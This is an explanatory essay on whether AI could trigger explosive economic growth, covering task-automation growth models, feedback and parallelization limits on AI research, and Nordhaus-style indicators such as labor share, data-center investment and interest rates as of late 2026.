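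Data from other companies could help, because they are unlikely to have had the same backlog. In December, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore greatly improve AI's research ability without changing the loss, or reduce the loss without automating much more research.

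## How tasks that resist automation delay or prevent the acceleration

Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth assumes that AI labor stays equally useful no matter how much of it there is. This assumption holds only when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1.

When σ is below 1, weak links (essential tasks that improve slowly) limit total output even if AI labor is plentiful. Suppose σ is 0.3, the tasks that AI does account for a tenth of costs, and AI labor then doubles while people keep doing everything else. A further 1 percent increase in AI labor raises output by only about 0.02 percent, instead of the 0.1 percent that the condition assumes. The feedback loop weakens with every doubling unless AI also takes over new tasks.

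### Almost all tasks and all tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began more than 200 years ago. In its model, people and machines perform each task with constant productivity, and the share of tasks that are automated rises on an assumed schedule. Growth can explode if AI automates every task in the production of both goods and ideas, because output can then be invested in more machines, which produce more output and more ideas. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit growth no matter how many machines the economy builds.

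Even a small share of unautomated tasks greatly limits output. Suppose all tasks cost the same at first and 95 percent of them become infinitely productive. With an elasticity of substitution of σ = 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold. At 99 percent it rises 7.2-fold, and at 100 percent output has no limit. This is why Jones expects most of the gains to come late, after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

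Those multiples apply only if nobody changes jobs. If people had been doing all the tasks and then moved into the remaining 5 percent, output would rise 72-fold. An economy could therefore become far richer without a Singularity.

### Machines that improve faster than people

Past automation has not made growth accelerate. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that many inventions since 1870 also automated parts of research. But American income per person kept growing by about 2 percent a year.

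Jones and Tonetti try to explain that record with a model in which businesses choose when to automate. Suppose a business pays a person $100 for a task that a machine could do for $120. Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, so if wages and the price of machines stay the same, the two costs become equal in about five years and the business switches. It saves nothing at first, but ten years later the machine does the task for about 30 percent less than a person would.

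In this account, automation raises productivity by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, TFP growth in private business up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Automation accounts for a smaller share of output growth, which also comes from adding workers and equipment. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a conversation with the two economists, puts that share at around half.

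To look ahead, they add research to the model, which creates a loop:

1. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas.
2. Ideas make machines much better and people slightly more productive.
3. Machines become cheaper than people at more tasks, and businesses switch.
4. Output grows, which pays for more research.

Research uses the same goods and services as everything else, so automating production automates research too.

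### The two simulations

Jones and Tonetti ran two simulations of the loop, with different assumptions about how fast machines improve. In both, people improve by 0.5 percent a year. In the first, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. In the second, all machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as in the computer industry.

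The results have changed between versions. Jones's slides from February 2026 showed a faster acceleration under historical patterns than the March draft does, and the May slides raised the figures for the second simulation considerably.

| Simulation | Result | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical patterns | Growth in 2075 (% a year) | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| All machines like computers | Growth in 2020 (% a year) | 4.2 | 4.7 |
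| All machines like computers | Growth in 2030 (% a year) | 6.1 | 7.3 |
| All machines like computers | Growth in 2040 (% a year) | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| All machines like computers | Income per person in 2050, as a multiple of the 2 percent trend | 7.4 | 23.5 |

Under historical patterns, AI makes surprisingly little difference for a long time. In 2075 income per person is about 13 percent higher than it would be with steady 2 percent growth. (The March draft dates this gain to 2060, but growth that rises gradually to 2.5 percent by 2075 can't produce it that early.)

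In the second simulation, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The dates are already wrong, because the simulation has income per person growing by more than 4 percent a year from 2020, while American labor productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. The result makes more sense as an interval of about 40 years, starting when all machines begin to improve as fast as computers.

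### If 3 percent of tasks always need people

Seventy years of data aren't enough to determine whether machines will eventually do every task, so Jones and Tonetti try three values for the share of tasks that are never automated: 3, 0 and −3 percent. At 0, people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The negative value represents a case in which machines have some ability at even the hardest task, so they become cheaper than people at every task once wages rise far enough.

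| Tasks never automated | Capital's share of income in the long run | Long-run growth, historical patterns | Long-run growth, all machines like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Falls to zero | Falls to about 0.5% a year | Falls to about 0.5% a year |
| 0% | Settles at 36–37% | Approaches 19% a year | Explodes |
| −3% | Rises to 100% | Explodes | Explodes |

If 3 percent of tasks always need people, the machines' output eventually becomes so abundant that it costs almost nothing, and the people who do those tasks earn nearly all of the economy's income. This is an extreme case of the Baumol effect. Growth then depends on how fast people get better at the remaining tasks.

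If historical patterns continue, growth follows nearly the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years. Whether machines can do every task therefore matters little for growth this century, unless automation becomes much faster.

When the share is 0, the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as:

feedback strength = (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ the economy's growth rate

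The automation rate is the percentage by which people's share of tasks shrinks each year. If automation follows historical patterns, this rate is 1.7 percent. The economy starts with total growth of 3 percent (including population growth), so the feedback strength is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) ÷ 3, or about 1. With an automation rate of 4 percent, as in the computer simulation, the feedback strength is about 2. A more exact formula gives 0.95 and 2.06.

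Growth explodes if the feedback strength is above 1. At 0.95, the growth rate instead rises very slowly toward 19 percent a year, which would double the economy every four years. So even the simulation that continues past trends eventually produces a transformed economy, but not within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

Weak links also slow the explosion in the second simulation. A single equation with the same starting growth and feedback strength reaches infinity in about 23 years. The full model takes about 40 years because machines first have to replace people in nearly all of the remaining tasks.

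### The two weakest inputs

Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the automation rate. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry that people could do and that already existed decades ago. They then asked what percentage of each task had been automated in various years, and averaged the answers with equal weights. By this measure, businesses had automated 33 percent of tasks by 1950 and 81 percent by 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". No historical survey exists to check it against, and a different list of tasks could produce a different trend.

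The other doubtful input is σ = 0.3. With the other numbers in the approximation unchanged, raising σ to 0.5 raises the feedback strength under historical patterns from about 1 to 1.3, and growth explodes. Halving the automation rate lowers it to 0.57, and growth eventually settles at 1.3 percent a year. A full recalculation would change the other numbers too, but the historical case is so close to the dividing line that a modest error in either input could move it across.

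### How fast automation would have to be

Davidson and colleagues added weak links to their own model and found that growth can still explode, provided that automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations help to show how fast that is. Even with unlimited machines, output cannot exceed a ceiling that depends on the people doing the remaining tasks:

ceiling = output if people did every task × (1 ÷ people's share of tasks)^(1/(1 − σ))

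As the share of tasks done by people shrinks, each remaining task gets more workers and the ceiling on output rises. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, the ceiling rises 2.7-fold each time that share halves.

| Time for people's share of tasks to halve | Growth of the ceiling (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 41 years (historical patterns) | 2.4 |
| 17 years (all machines like computers, at the start) | 6 |
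| 5 years | 22 |
| 2 years | 64 |

For growth to keep accelerating, the ceiling on output has to rise faster and faster, so each halving of the share of tasks not yet automated must take less time than the one before. A burst of automation that stops at 90 percent of tasks gives a large one-time gain.

The two papers differ mainly on where that speed could come from. Jones and Tonetti model a single stock of ideas that improves all kinds of machines together. In their historical simulation, one percent more research eventually makes machines about 1.4 percent better. Davidson and colleagues treat software and chips as separate fields, and they put the gain for chips at 5 percent. In their model, AI can improve very quickly even if research in most fields produces gains slowly.

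They also treat automation differently. Jones and Tonetti infer its pace from the past, whereas Davidson and colleagues assume that AI has automated a given share of each kind of work and calculate what follows. The six-year simulation by Davidson and colleagues is therefore compatible with a forecast that software research will not be fully automated for decades.

### Critics of the slow forecasts

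Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little about AI, and that an economist could have built it ten years ago. He objects, among other things, that the model spreads new ideas over all tasks, whereas companies will aim their research at the tasks that hold output back, since those are the most valuable to automate. This criticism is reasonable, but companies had the same incentive in the past, so the historical automation rate already reflects some of the incentive's effect.

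Coey also doubts that the historical parameters will hold, because AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work. In Jones and Tonetti's calibration, one percent more research eventually adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. If AI raised that to half a percent, the feedback strength under historical patterns would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Coey also suggests that AI will let more researchers work together without duplicating effort, but this would not change the result, because the model already assumes no duplication.

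People may also use AI to do the bottleneck tasks better, but in the model a machine does a task either entirely or not at all. A nurse with a good AI assistant might care for more patients even if nursing were never automated. In the case where 3 percent of tasks always need people, long-run growth equals the rate at which people become more productive. If AI raised that rate from 0.5 to 3 percent a year, growth would settle at 3 percent, which is healthy by historical standards but not explosive.

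Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks the real disagreement is about robots. He expects robots to do general labor as well as a typical person by around 2030, and the economy to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030, AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that the economy needs in order to grow.

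McCluskey's evidence is mostly the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, which he believes will carry over to physical work. He argues that robot software can already learn about as well as people do and mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining hardware work is fairly ordinary engineering. But success at cognitive tasks is only weak evidence about physical ones. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because more than 20 years have passed since a driverless car completed a famous desert race in 2005. McCluskey's forecast would need robots to spread much faster than self-driving cars have.

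Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI debated the same issue in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023. Besiroglu argued that AI would turn labor into something companies can build more of, like equipment, and that the value of automating human work would attract enormous investment. Clancy expected the tasks AI could not do to hold back the rest, and thought that experiments and the adoption of new technology would still take time. Besiroglu's point about investment is strongest when σ is low, because the remaining human tasks then receive a growing share of income. Yet rising costs in teaching and nursing have given companies a similar incentive for decades, and neither job is close to being automated.

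### Capability and efficiency in AI research

Automation could move fastest in AI research, but that field has weak links too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can already do.

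With progress only in efficiency, a laboratory might have a million AI programmers waiting for a few people to decide what to test. With progress only in capability, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, so the number of AI researchers never grows. Tadepalli shows that software progress can keep accelerating, with the number of chips and human researchers fixed, only if two ratios are both above 1:

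- efficiency growth ÷ growth of research inputs
- rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research inputs)

He estimates the first at 1.07 and the second at 3.45 for recent AI progress. The first ratio is barely above the threshold because the efficiency of AI software has grown about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than research staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold.

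The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. The part of the trend that comes from better software is enough to shrink people's share of AI research tasks by about 69 percent a year. The historical rate for tasks in American business is 1.7 percent a year.

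That difference helps explain why forecasts disagree so much. The 69 percent figure assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and that real research resembles METR's tests. Some short tasks, such as recognizing a promising idea, may resist automation for reasons unrelated to length. In Owen and Bye's experiment, models with thousands of hours of computing time could not match a training method that people had invented.

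Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible input values to account for uncertainty. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of them. He warns against reading this share as a probability, because the ranges he drew from reflect only how much published estimates disagree. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the combinations, and estimates of its growth rate differ by about a factor of ten, more than those of any other input. Measuring efficiency better would therefore narrow the uncertainty more than measuring anything else in the model better.

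The model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what they need for experiments, which Epoch AI considers a serious bottleneck. Even a ratio well above 1 would therefore not guarantee an acceleration.

### Research that cannot all happen at once

Adding AI researchers also helps less if they have to wait for one another. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to make improvements, test them and then build on the results.

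Suppose a research project needs 1,000 one-day experiments, 50 of which must run one after another because each depends on the previous result. The project takes 1,000 days with one set of equipment, and still takes 50 days with unlimited equipment. Faster chips could shorten each experiment, and an accurate simulator might let researchers run some of the 50 at the same time, but someone has to develop these tools first.

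Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that standard growth models have ignored them. The outcome depends on how fast they improve:

- If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the standard models are right and progress can explode.
- If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers grows, progress still explodes, but later.
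- If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their work. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would. Nobody has measured which of the three cases applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed period to find the team size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work.

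In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, which he calls the generation time. If each AI system takes six months to build its successor, and each successor has the square of its predecessor's capability (2, 4, 16, 256 and so on), capability after five years is a number with 309 digits, but still finite. If each successor instead adds just one unit of capability but takes half as long to build as the one before, the build times (6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on) add up to 12 months. In theory, there are then infinitely many generations within a year, and capability passes every limit in that time.

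A mathematical singularity therefore requires the time between generations of AI systems to shrink toward zero. The usual equations for self-improving AI allow this because they treat progress as continuous and include no minimum time for training or testing a new system.

Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity at a finite date. If A is capability, one such case is:

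dA/dt = A × log(A)

Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10^20 after three, yet it is finite at every date. Economists' models usually use powers of A instead, and in those models any growth faster than exponential makes A infinite in finite time. They therefore exclude, by assumption, growth that is faster than exponential but keeps A finite.

Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time. This limit makes a singularity in the strict sense less likely, but it is a much weaker argument against very rapid change. If the doubling time of AI labor stayed at six months, there would be about a thousand times as much AI labor after five years.

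## What economy-wide data can reveal about an approaching Singularity

Robert Gordon forecasts that output per hour will grow by 1.20 percent a year until 2040, which implies no Singularity before then. He extrapolates from the slow productivity growth of most of the computer age. This method is sensible as long as the causes of growth stay the same, but it can't detect a change in those causes. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of past trends, an economy whose growth eventually explodes and one that slows to 0.5 percent growth look almost the same for 75 years.

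A better test would look for changes that should come before growth takes off. William Nordhaus designed several such tests, based on a model of how a Singularity might happen.

### Nordhaus's model

In the model, companies combine labor with "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves at a steady rate. Output grows as follows:

growth of output = capital's share × (growth of capital + improvement of capital) + labor's share × growth of labor

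If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two inputs is below 1, capital's share shrinks and its rapid improvement matters less and less. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises toward 100 percent, so nearly all output comes from an input that the economy can make more of.

Suppose capital's share has reached 100 percent, capital improves by 10 percent a year, and investment adds another 5 percent a year to the stock of machines. Output grows by 15 percent a year. After seven years each machine produces twice as much, so the same fraction of output buys twice as many new machines relative to the existing stock. Investment now adds 10 percent a year, and output grows by 20 percent. After 14 years it grows by 30 percent, even though machines still improve by only 10 percent a year.

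Nordhaus also simulated the whole process, with a constant number of workers and a σ of 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks toward zero, but their wages are rising by 200 percent a year by year 80, because output grows faster than their share shrinks.

### The tests and their results

The table lists what the model predicts for the years before a Singularity and what Nordhaus found in American data, most of which end between 2012 and 2015.

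| Test | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| σ between labor and capital | Above 1 | About 1, and not reliably different from it |
| Productivity growth | Rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rises toward 100% | Rose by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Fell slowly after 1960 |
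| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises toward 100% | Rose slowly |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rises, if statisticians miss gains in computers | No broad rise |
| Prices of capital goods | Fall rapidly | Fell slowly, except for computers |
| Wage growth | Rises | Slowed |

The first six tests come from a 2017 revision of the paper. According to a forum discussion titled *Are we approaching the singularity?*, other versions use the last two tests instead of those on σ and on productivity outside information technology. The test on productivity outside information technology checks whether official figures understate how much computers have improved. If they did, companies that use computers would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs.

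In the 2017 version, four of the six tests were negative or ambiguous and two were weakly positive. Nordhaus defined the Singularity as the point when the economy grows by more than 20 percent a year, which in the simulation happens once capital's share passes 80 percent. If that share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to make up 80 percent of all capital. Nordhaus therefore concluded that the Singularity was not near.

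### Whether Nordhaus tested the right model

In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that the evidence was even less favorable than the tests suggested, because the best estimates put σ below 1. But he called the model "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity" and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fit the data better. The failed tests are stronger evidence against Nordhaus's route to a Singularity than against other routes.

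*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) argues that the world economy has two modes of growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's desire to consume most of their income now limits investment. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits investment. A switch between modes could be more abrupt than the century of gradual change that Nordhaus's tests look for, although Hanson expected the switch to be about 150 years away.

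Jones and Tonetti's more recent model shows that a test based on a rising capital share can miss an approaching Singularity. In one of their simulations, growth explodes while capital's share of income settles at 36 to 37 percent, below its 2023 level of 42 percent.

Nordhaus's dates also assume that slow trends will continue unchanged, which a Singularity would prevent. One forum participant objects that the tests use a small amount of short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions, but still considers slow growth evidence for a later date. The participant argues that periods of acceleration tend to cluster together, so after some 40 years of relative stagnation, they would add at least 20 to 40 years to a forecast based on the long history of accelerating growth. This seems a reasonable use of the record, since it delays the forecast date without ruling out any outcome.

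### The tests in late 2026

American productivity growth has risen since the end of 2019, as Nordhaus's test requires, but the increase began about three years before ChatGPT appeared. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that the increase probably reflects earlier causes and that AI's effect on total productivity is still small. One possible cause is that employers are getting more out of their existing staff. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) notes that the average private-sector workweek has stayed at around 34 hours for three years while output has grown, and asks how much of the gain will last once employers have used up the slack.

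Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports an opposing claim that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from their earlier investment in AI. Official figures now show slower growth in 2025 than in 2024, so that year is weak evidence of a liftoff. Manufacturing has hardly shared in the recovery, with output per hour growing by only 0.3 percent a year since 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

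Labor's share of nonfarm business output was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.3 percent is capital's share as Nordhaus broadly defines it. At Nordhaus's rate of increase, 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach 80 percent in about 70 years, around 2096, which is close to the date projected from data eleven years older.

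The decline in labor's share also has many causes besides AI. The share hovered around 63 percent in the late twentieth century and began to fall in the early 2000s, long before generative AI. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) lists technological change, the rise of "superstar" firms and higher markups as explanations that economists have studied. GDN Online adds weaker unions and globalization. The New York Fed article also finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles those in earlier recoveries and took place within industries. This does not exclude AI, which could reduce labor's share inside every industry.

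Part of the fall is a matter of labeling. Jared Bernstein, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, cites work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on American companies that changed their legal form to pay less tax. The change turned some of their owners' pay into profit on paper, and Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to it. Bernstein also gives a simple formula:

change in labor's share (%) = growth of hourly pay − inflation − productivity growth

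In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 0.7 percent after inflation and productivity rose 2.4 percent. Labor's share should therefore have fallen by about 1.7 percent, or 0.9 percentage points. This estimate is rough because it uses consumer prices instead of the prices businesses charge. Anything that raises prices faster than pay can lower labor's share. Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that oil-driven inflation had left workers' total real pay flat or slightly lower. He also thinks the productivity gains behind record profit margins largely predate the AI boom.

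The test on information capital has changed most. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) reports that companies now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centers and their equipment. All other private investment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24, so data centers and their equipment now make up about 13 percent of private investment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) projects average spending of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the American railroad or electrification booms reached.

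This is much stronger evidence than Nordhaus had, but it reflects what companies hope to earn. Companies spent heavily on telecommunications networks in the late 1990s, and no Singularity followed. Computers also wear out or become obsolete within years, so they make up a smaller share of the capital stock than of new investment.

Capital goods prices and wage growth, by contrast, show no sign of a Singularity. An approaching Singularity should make capital goods much cheaper, but Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centers has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. It should also accelerate wage growth, but real hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent.

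### What the boom has added to GDP

Total GDP is a poor indicator at this stage because building data centers raises it whether or not AI turns out to be useful. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate this effect.

By the third quarter of 2026, annual spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. But American companies import most of the equipment, and these imports, worth about 1 percent of GDP, add nothing to domestic output. In the simulation, the buildout alone has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or a little over 0.1 percentage points of growth a year since the boom began in mid-2024.

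The stock boom has had as large an effect on the economy as the buildout. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch, and shareholders spend more as their wealth grows. Together, the buildout and the stock boom have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

These estimates leave out any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman calls "debatable and not large". They may also be somewhat low. In *What If?*, which describes the simulations, he warns that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it using data from calmer times.

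The model implies that if the boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. Like the present boost, that slowdown would provide little evidence about the technology.

### How long a faster trend takes to show

Productivity growth jumps around from year to year, so a real change in its trend can go unnoticed for a long time. Averaging over n years reduces random variation by a factor of √n. A common standard is to wait until the change is twice as large as the variation that remains:

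years needed = (2 × typical yearly variation ÷ change in trend)²

| Typical yearly variation (points) | Years to detect a 1-point rise | Years to detect a 3-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | less than 1 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 16 | 2 |

Typical variation here means the standard deviation. If it is 1.5 points, economists have only an even chance of detecting a one-point rise in trend growth after nine years, because random variation will hold average growth below the new trend half the time. For an 80 percent chance, they would have to wait about 18 years.

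The calculation also assumes they know the old trend exactly. If they estimate it from the 12 years between 2007 and 2019, the nine years become 36. By the same standard, the American recovery since 2019 could still be chance. Productivity growth is 0.8 percentage points higher than in the previous cycle, but the random error in that comparison is about 0.7 percentage points.

A three-point rise, by contrast, shows up in a year or two. Economy-wide figures would quickly confirm an explosion that had already begun but give little warning of it.

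### A sector that doubles every year

Suppose a new sector produces 0.1 percent of GDP and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent and the new sector's relative prices stay the same.

| Year | Sector's share of GDP (%) | Growth of the whole economy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 30.0 | 19.6 |
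| 10 | 45.7 | 31.4 |

For the first four years the sector adds less than a percentage point to growth, which is hard to distinguish from yearly variation of 1.5 points. The acceleration becomes unmistakable in year 7. Three years later the sector makes up nearly half of the economy, and growth has passed Nordhaus's 20 percent threshold.

Anyone who looked at the sector's own sales would have noticed it in the first year. Carollo and colleagues report that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output.

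Real sectors seldom keep doubling for a decade, and their prices usually fall as they grow. If output doubled each year but the price fell by 40 percent, sales would rise by only 20 percent a year. After ten years the sector would make up about 0.5 percent of GDP instead of 46 percent. Computers followed a path more like this one in the two decades before the AI boom, when their share of business income fell even though companies used far more computing power.

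A shortage of money or materials can also stop growth. If spending on data centers doubled three more times relative to GDP, it would reach 20 percent of GDP, more than all private investment today. That would require either a much richer economy or the loss of most other investment and some consumption.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Interest rates could give an earlier signal, since they depend on what lenders and borrowers expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed this test in a forum post and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for later either. In both cases they lend less and borrow more, which pushes up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. A common formula is:

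real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 2 and everyone becomes certain that consumption will grow by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the rate rises by 16 percentage points.

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

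Low interest rates are good evidence that investors do not consider explosive growth nearly certain, but weaker evidence that they dismiss it. Suppose lenders see a 10 percent chance that a dollar paid in 30 years will be worth nothing to them, because everyone will be either enormously rich or dead. A 30-year bond then loses 10 percent of its value, which raises its yield by about 0.35 percentage points a year. Even a 50 percent chance would raise it by only 2.3 points.

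An increase of 0.35 points is hard to attribute to AI. Estimates of the natural rate of interest, roughly the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, have risen after decades of decline. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) describes how Federal Reserve officials have debated both AI and government budgets as influences on the rate.

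The direction of the effect is also in doubt. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were largest around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

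In the simplest model, these declines in yields mean that with each release, investors either lowered their expectations of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or became less worried about extinction. It would be odd for good news about AI progress to lower growth expectations. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, such as AI profits going to wealthy people who save much of their income, or a richer government becoming a safer borrower. Their data can't show which explanation is right, but that yields moved at all suggests investors take large effects from AI seriously.

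One of these explanations could make the interest-rate test useless. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI automates most labor and growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. In this kind of model the gains go to people who own shares, so others may expect little improvement in their lives and want safe savings.

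Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of expected growth on saving depends on the kind of growth. If growth meant only more of today's goods, people would have little reason to save for it. But if it meant new goods, such as a treatment that adds ten healthy years, they might save more to afford them.

Investment spending suggests different expectations. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expect roughly double that in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, argues that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In their model, the planned investment makes sense if a boom would raise AI-sector productivity about 2.7-fold. The investment is better evidence of what technology executives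 believe than of what will happen, though they may invest partly because they fear falling behind a rival.

### Which indicators would move first

The likely order, from earliest to latest, is:

1. **Share prices and long-term interest rates.** They can move decades ahead, because they depend only on expectations. Share prices are easier to read, since economists disagree about which way interest rates should go.
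2. **Investment in chips and data centers.** Companies have to build computing capacity before they can sell its output, so this should move a few years ahead.
3. **AI companies' sales.** They show that customers are paying, at a time when the sector is still too small to affect the total.
4. **Information capital's share of all capital.** It follows investment slowly, because buildings and older machines last for decades.
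5. **Labor's share of income.** It should fall once machines replace people across much of the economy, though in some models it never falls far.
6. **Economy-wide productivity growth.** It comes last, after the new sector has become large and other companies have reorganized around it.

The order of the indicators is partly a matter of judgment, and some of them share causes. For example, Liberty Street Economics' *The R*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026) finds that the structural changes that move the natural rate of interest also move labor's share of income, so changes in the two are not independent signs.

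Share prices and investment have already risen sharply, but the increase in productivity growth is still small enough to be due to chance. This pattern could appear a few years before a takeoff or during an investment boom that will disappoint. AI companies' sales should be the earliest way to tell the two apart, because mistaken optimism can keep share prices and construction high for years but can't make customers keep doubling their spending.
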